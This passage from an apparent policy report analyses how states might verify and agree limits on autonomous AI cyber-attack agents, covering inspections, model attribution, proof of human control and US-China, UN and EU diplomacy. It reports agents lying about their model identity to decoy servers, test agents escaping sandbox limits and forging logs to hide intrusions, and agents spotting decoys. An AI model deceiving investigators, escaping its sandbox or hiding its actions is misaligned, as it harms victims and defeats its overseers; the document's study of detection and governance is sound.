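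Such programmes work best when a violation needs many people. A secret data centre requires builders, engineers, suppliers and managers, any of whom might talk. But one engineer can fine-tune a model for cyber tasks, and a small trusted team can build an attack scaffold.

Scher and colleagues hope that people who work on a secret superintelligence project will report it because they fear the result. Government hackers are less likely to fear the results of their work, and reporting an operation could reveal classified targets.

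Challenge inspections have a further weakness when the evidence is digital. Under the draft treaty, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. It could not dismantle a large data centre unnoticed in that time, but it could easily copy a fine-tuned model to a portable drive and erase the original. The treaty's Executive Council, whose first two members would be the US and China, would also have to agree to each inspection, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. AMC Insights proposes that unusual patterns of computing trigger inspections automatically, which avoids the veto but would rarely expose a job as small as fine-tuning.

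Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification when evidence is unclear, then investigating the suspicious site or team more closely, and demanding more intrusive access only if doubts remain. For narrow limits, most cases would probably end at the first step, with an explanation that nobody could disprove.

### Identifying the model and scaffold behind an attack

Attackers can't fully control some of the evidence available to victims. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. Investigators could use such traces to check whether attackers had obtained a restricted tool or model.

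In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers to identify the model behind an agent. To reach what look like valuable passwords, an agent has to name its model or write a plausible record of the change it is making. Agents often give a false name, usually that of an older model. But models also differ in how they write, so the researchers compared each agent's text with samples from known models. Using both the stated name and the writing style, they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

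A defender can try to identify an agent's scaffold from its behavior. One test keeps a request waiting and measures how long the scaffold takes to time out. Another shows the agent a password. Some scaffolds hide part of a password before the model reads it, so if the agent later tries to log in with the shortened version, that suggests it is using one of them. With four possible scaffolds, this method identified the right one in 92% of runs.

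The technique is promising but new. It works only if the attacker enters a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent that recognised 97% of open-source decoys when given clues about what to look for. Identifying a private fine-tune would be harder, because investigators may have no samples of its writing. Identifying the model also doesn't prove a violation. If the attacker used a public open-weight model with a home-made scaffold, it's possible that no exporter or provider broke a rule.

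A match is most useful when it points to a hosted model, because the provider can then search its logs for the attacker's account. The match and the logs together might show who got around the customer checks, which neither could show alone.

### Could a state prove that a person was in control?

Proving human control requires a different kind of evidence, because an approved attack and an unapproved one can send identical commands to the victim. The best evidence would be the agency's own log, which could show that a named officer approved a list of targets at a certain time, and that the agent then kept to those targets and stopped when told to.

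Intelligence agencies will not share such logs. A rival who read one would learn which networks an agency had entered, how it got in and what it wanted, and could then shut down every current operation. Scher and colleagues expect military and intelligence services to resist monitoring even of their data centres, which are far less sensitive than operational logs. Their proposal would allow special procedures for sensitive sites.

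A state might partly solve this by depositing a hash of each approval with a neutral body before the operation begins. If an agent later caused a crisis, the state could release that one approval, and the neutral body could confirm that it was genuine and written in advance. This would not prove the officer understood what she signed, and a state could deposit approvals for operations it never ran. The number of deposits might also reveal how busy the agency was. Daley warns that even harmless-looking compliance data can expose such patterns, especially once an AI combines it with other information.

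Without the logs, investigators have to infer autonomy from the attack itself. Speed is the easiest clue to find. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' tests, an agent running Grok 4.6 gave its true name and then, within 0.4 seconds, four false ones. That speed rules out a person typing, but not an ordinary script. Text that suits an unfamiliar situation and arrives within seconds is better evidence of a language model, though it doesn't show who chose the target or whether someone approved the plan beforehand.

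Pauses are just as ambiguous. An agent that stops before each damaging step and resumes during office hours in one time zone may be waiting for an officer's approval, but it may also be waiting for the victim's staff to go home or following instructions to look supervised. The agent in the air-base example was silent for three weeks, and the contractor could not have told whether anyone was in charge of it.

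The apparent purpose of an attack may be more revealing. For *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours studying public traces of OpenAI agents that had reportedly targeted the Australian government and other organisations. The agents had been looking for health and trade statistics, and when they couldn't retrieve them, they used outside services to get around the limits of their sandbox. The investigators inferred that someone had given the agents a research task, possibly as a test. The use of intrusive methods for such an ordinary goal suggests that nobody had planned an attack. But some of the agents' tactics had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

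Investigators learn most from the attacker's own machines. Pasquini and colleagues describe a case in which the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified the model and the scaffold from session logs the attacker had exposed by mistake. Such logs can include a person's instructions. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for examining the memory, disk and network traffic of systems that run several agents, partly to work out whether a person, a machine or both produced each file. But investigators rarely obtain an attacker's machines, and a careful state is less likely than a criminal to leave its logs exposed.

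Terms such as "fully automated" can also mislead. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers' system gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. Those traces may show that software carried out the attack, but people still chose to use that software. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. The agents may have done nearly all the work, yet a government could truthfully say that a human was involved in a similar operation.

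Outsiders can sometimes show that an AI agent carried out an attack, but they can rarely show that nobody approved it. A state that did keep a person in control would struggle to prove it after an accident, because the records that could clear it are the ones it least wants to release.

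## What could states agree on?

Rival governments can rarely check whether each other's hackers obey a limit, but they might still agree to one if each side has its own reasons to obey it or would lose little if the other cheated. The chances of agreement therefore depend on who would gain, who would lose, and which forum could adopt the limit.

### Four routes to an agreement

| Route | Members | How members decide | Legal force |
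|---|---|---|---|
| Amend an export-control regime (Wassenaar) | 42 states, including the US and Russia but not China | Consensus | None until members change their own laws |
| Extend a voluntary code (Pall Mall) | 27 states, including the US but not China or Russia | Each state chooses whether to endorse it | None |
| Agree on a UN norm | All 193 UN members | Consensus in the UN's cyber talks | None, although some norms restate binding law |
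| Make a US-China arrangement | Two | Both must agree | None so far, although they could sign a treaty |

Of these options, amending the Wassenaar lists is the most likely to lead to penalties, because members enforce the lists through national law. Russia could block an addition, though, and a new entry would restrict China's purchases but not its sales.

The Pall Mall code is easier to extend because states that object can stay out. The code already acknowledges that AI will probably make intrusion tools more available and harder to monitor, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*.

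Past practice suggests that any agreement will be informal. Dumbacher (2025) notes in *The Path of Most Resistance* that states have signed binding treaties on some technologies that do physical damage, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, but have made only informal arrangements, at best, for information technologies such as the internet. Dumbacher argues that this is because arms control has relied on tests, quantities and uses that other countries can see. Cybercrime treaties are a partial exception because they are binding, but they require governments to prosecute criminals and don't restrain the governments' own hackers.

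### The UN norms and the Global Mechanism

In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques. Under another, they should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law.

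The norm on malicious tools is the closest thing to a worldwide rule on attack agents. It doesn't mention AI, but a commercial platform built to break into networks would seem to qualify as a malicious tool, while a general coding agent would not. The norm is also easy to meet, because a government could say it was "seeking to prevent" the spread of such tools if it licensed a few exports and ignored everything its citizens published.

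*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role* reports that the working group that ran the UN's cyber talks until 2025 agreed in its final report that AI models had made malicious activity easier. It also reports that the European Union and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority, while the US and Israel opposed detailed work on them. The US and Israel considered such work outside the mandate of both the group and its permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. Neither the norms nor the working group's report contains a rule specific to AI agents.

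The article also argues that states can apply the existing norms to AI, since the norms concern behaviour and intent. That would make the diplomatic task fairly small. Members of the Global Mechanism could agree on a sentence saying that "malicious tools" include agents designed to gain unauthorised access. This wouldn't stop anyone from building such agents, but victims could cite it as an agreed standard when they complained about a country that let companies sell them to anyone.

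Negotiators need consensus to adopt even one sentence. Breaking Defense reports that campaigners against autonomous weapons took their case to the UN in New York after a decade of vetoes in Geneva. Cyber negotiators could also go to the General Assembly, which can adopt a resolution by majority vote. They would get their text sooner, but probably without the votes of some states that have the strongest AI agents.

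### What Washington and Beijing want from each other

The US and China, whose companies train the strongest models, can act without a consensus of 193 countries. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Wire China reports that US media had listed the misuse of open-source tools by such actors among the summit's topics.

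By September, Washington's priority in its AI talks with Beijing had reportedly become curbing AI-directed cyberattacks, while Beijing wanted to reopen the export controls on advanced chips (Nikkei, cited in Stan, 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, says the US had suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent attacks. Both reports rely on anonymous sources.

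It would be hard for the US to trade chips for Chinese restraint in hacking. The chips would keep working after a deal collapsed, while China could resume hacking the next day and might not get caught. The US would be giving up a lasting advantage for a promise it couldn't check. China might also object to sharing information about how attackers use its models, because the details could expose its own intelligence services.

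The self-policing idea could still work against criminals. If a gang split an attack between an American model and a Chinese one, the two companies might recognise the attack by sharing information, even if neither could detect it alone. It would not work against state hackers, because an American company that described a Chinese intelligence operation to a Chinese laboratory might only be warning the operators.

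The September summit fell short of the American agenda. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that it ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official sentences from each side that match almost word for word and don't mention cyberattacks.

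*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. The Shenzhen meeting later in November added only the unwritten understanding on human control in military decisions.

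Sceptics doubt that the dialogue will achieve much. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) points out that American officials had wanted a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. Instead, the governments squeezed AI into pre-summit talks on trade and other issues.

### How the incident channel might work

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter a good deal for cyber agents.

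Suppose OpenAI's test models had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face. The US government could have used the channel to explain that the attack was an accident. But Hugging Face discovered the real intrusion before OpenAI did, so a Chinese victim might well have done the same. Reuters reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by forging logs. A Chinese investigator who found forged logs would have had good reason to suspect American spies.

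The channel would therefore be more useful if either side could also use it to ask questions. China could describe the intrusion and ask whether an American laboratory had lost control of an agent, and the US could check with its few large developers within hours. The US might lie to protect a real operation, but even one lie would leave China little reason to believe its later explanations.

### The White House Accord and the Five Eyes warning

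The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is an agreement between a government and its own industry. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The December Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

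None of the reported commitments is specific to cyber agents. The January standards could fill that gap, for instance by requiring companies to keep monitoring on when they test a model's hacking skill. China could then set the same rule for its own laboratories. With matching domestic rules, the two governments would not need to negotiate, and neither would have to admit following the other.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning on 22 June. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reports the alliance's forecast that AI would transform hacking on a timeline that "is not years, it is months". The three-page statement was light on detail and mostly repeated standard advice, such as patching quickly. The alliance told defenders to use AI but, in Reuters' account, proposed no limit on anyone else's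 use. That is unsurprising, because the five governments run their own offensive cyber programmes.

### A ban on autonomous attacks on power grids

Brookings' *Secure Power* (2020) suggested that the US and China agree to avoid threatening behaviour inside each other's electricity grids. Both countries worry about their own grids and had previously discussed restraint in civilian infrastructure. The paper also said the two countries could word the deal to avoid conflict with the US strategy of confronting hackers in foreign networks.

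The two countries could each promise not to let an AI agent attack the other's power grid without human approval. In peacetime this would add little to the UN norm on critical infrastructure, which applies whether a person or a machine causes the blackout. It would matter more in a crisis, when an agent that one side had hidden in a substation's computers might lose contact with its operators and shut off the power while their government was trying to negotiate.

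The main difficulty is that an attacker has to enter the grid long before turning anything off. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that this preparation is hard to distinguish from espionage. If the ban covered only the final attack, both countries could leave agents in place. If it covered any intrusion into a power company, it would also forbid ordinary spying, which neither government is likely to give up. China might have more to lose, because US officials have accused it since 2023 of hiding in American infrastructure to prepare for a conflict.

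Power companies usually separate the office network, which holds email and contracts, from the network that controls the equipment. States could perhaps agree to ban autonomous agents from the control network, whatever they were doing there, in a rule that did not cover the office network. Spies would lose some useful technical information but keep most of their usual sources.

Some evidence suggests that China would consider a deal of this kind. Responsible Statecraft cites a RAND study, based on interviews with Chinese and American cyber experts, that found some openness to a bilateral agreement. The nearest precedent is less encouraging. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. That deal also left ordinary espionage alone, and by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking it.

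### Proposals for Europe and the middle powers

In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that the EU should press for international constraints on autonomous cyber weapons, similar to those under discussion for lethal autonomous weapons. They propose red lines around civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals and nuclear command systems. At a minimum, they want governments to require political approval and a documented risk assessment before any high-risk deployment.

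The EU is not well placed to ask for this. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that its diplomacy will work only with credible deterrence behind it, and they think Europe lags in the necessary capabilities. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so European diplomats would be asking other states to accept a limit that the Act does not impose on EU members' armed forces.

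Another of their ideas, that governments cut off attackers' access to the services they rely on, looks more achievable. Large autonomous operations need models, cloud computing, hosting and often payment services. The EU already regulates many of the companies that provide these, and it could act without agreement from the United States or China. This approach would work less well against attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

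Countries without their own frontier models also want their defenders to have access to such models. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in 15 countries in June, but the export directive that month showed how quickly foreign users could lose access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they act together. A group of them could, for example, offer to adopt the same customer checks as the US in return for guaranteed access for their hospitals and power companies. Each would have little to bargain with alone, but American companies would want to keep a large group of countries as a market.

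The UK's G20 presidency may give it a better opportunity than most states have. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests using the presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but says this would need US and Chinese support. Reuters reports that the US urged members at this year's G20 meetings to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. A modest proposal, such as opening the US-China incident channel to other G20 members, would be easier to reconcile with that position than new rules.

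### Why criminals and runaway agents are easier subjects

Most of these plans ask governments to restrain their own services, which have strong reasons to refuse. Just Security describes fully autonomous operations as extraordinarily valuable to states. The Institute for Peace and Diplomacy (2026) doubts that the US-China talks will soon produce binding commitments, partly because Washington says it is negotiating from a position of superiority. The institute sees more room for agreement on keeping dangerous models from non-state actors.

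A country that keeps such limits also loses less if the other cheats. If the US stopped using agents against Chinese networks but China kept using them against American networks, the US would be worse off than with no deal. If American companies kept criminals off their models and Chinese companies didn't, some criminals would switch to Chinese models, but American banks would probably be no worse off than before. Each government therefore has some reason to act even if it distrusts the other.

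A state would also benefit from limiting the spread of its own agents, for example with an expiry date or a cap on the number of copies, whatever its rivals did. An agent that copies itself without limit can hurt the state that launched it. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (Rosen and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that the NotPetya attack, which Western governments attribute to Russia, paralysed companies in Russia too.

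Governments also have some legal tools for dealing with criminals. In October 2025 they met in Hanoi to sign a cybercrime treaty, which Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* calls the first binding UN treaty on the subject. The treaty requires members to outlaw dealing in programs designed or adapted mainly for illegal hacking. A model fine-tuned and sold for ransomware would arguably count, but a general coding model would not. The treaty takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. The US did not sign in Hanoi.

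But a shared interest doesn't guarantee results. The International Counter Ransomware Initiative has 74 members and has discussed AI at its summits, yet The Record found few signs that it was directly suppressing ransomware gangs. Many gangs work from Russia, which seldom prosecutes those that attack foreigners.

Open-weight models would be another point of dispute. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, the China specialist Kyle Chan warns that a few hundred dollars now buys access to models that can program better than almost any human. The US and China could both worry about this but disagree about the remedy. Chinese labs release the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American labs mostly sell access to theirs. A ban on publishing models with strong hacking skills would hurt Chinese companies and help their American competitors, so China would probably accept checks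 on hosted models much more readily.

### The objection that a deal would legitimise state hacking

An agreement that kept attack agents from criminals but did not restrict governments would imply that governments may have them. Csernatoni and Pawlak already worry that offensive cyber operations are becoming normal. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a division between those allowed a weapon and those denied it can last. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states and required other members to forgo nuclear weapons, and many of those members still consider it unfair. A small country under a similar cyber treaty would give up the agents and remain a target for the states that kept them.

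Governments would also decide who counts as a criminal. Human-rights groups opposed the UN cybercrime treaty because they feared that repressive governments would use it against journalists and dissidents. Governments could misuse a rule that denied AI agents to "malicious actors" in the same way, and might also apply it to security researchers who embarrassed them.

The objection is a better reason to draft the agreement carefully than to have none. States already use these agents, and the US strategy openly promotes them, so having no agreement on criminal use wouldn't make governments more restrained. Drafters could state that nothing in the text permits an operation that international law forbids, and include at least one limit on states, such as a promise to keep autonomous agents out of nuclear command systems. Adopting matching national rules would carry less risk than a treaty, because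 the rules wouldn't create an official class of permitted users.

### Which limits have the best chance

The table ranks the limits by how likely the US and China are to accept them, starting with the likeliest.

| Limit | Who gains | Who loses | Likeliest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks on hosted cyber agents | Both governments, and most businesses | Small defenders who can't pass the checks | Matching national rules after US-China talks |
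| Limits on agents that spread by themselves | Everyone with a network, including the attacker | States that want automatic retaliation | A US-China statement, then a UN norm |
| Export controls on purpose-built attack tools | Likely targets of foreign buyers | Vendors, and penetration testers abroad | Wassenaar and Pall Mall, alongside China's own list |
| No autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems or power grids | Civilians, and governments that fear escalation | States that rely on threatening infrastructure | A US-China statement |
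| No public weights for cyber-specialised fine-tunes | Victims of crime, and sellers of closed models | Open-weight developers, and independent defenders | A voluntary code at most |
| Limits on exploit data and training environments | Victims, if the limit delays attackers | AI developers and security researchers | National declaration duties |
| Human approval for every state operation | Targets of state hacking | Every state with a strong cyber service | Domestic rules |

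States could agree on customer checks first, because the leading American companies already use them and China has long required real-name registration for online services. The two governments could simply announce that they expect any company hosting a cyber agent to check its customers. The same checks would apply to hosted fine-tunes.

Limits on spread are almost as attractive, but their success would depend on armed forces that prefer to keep their options secret. Export controls rank high because China and the Wassenaar members are both working on lists of attack technology. They could compare those lists without joining a common regime, though each side would want exceptions for friendly states.

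In the fourth row, nuclear command is much easier to agree on than power grids. The Lima statement of 2024 is a precedent, and neither side wants an agent to make the other think a nuclear strike is coming. Power grids are harder because military planners have long treated them as targets in war.

Limits on training data would be among the hardest measures to agree on because they would burden defenders in every country and neither government could tell whether the other was complying. A general rule on human approval would be even harder to agree on because it would cover the daily work of intelligence services. A government might well adopt such a rule at home, where it could write its own exceptions.

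A serious accident could change this order quickly. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after they learned during the Cuban missile crisis how slowly their messages travelled.
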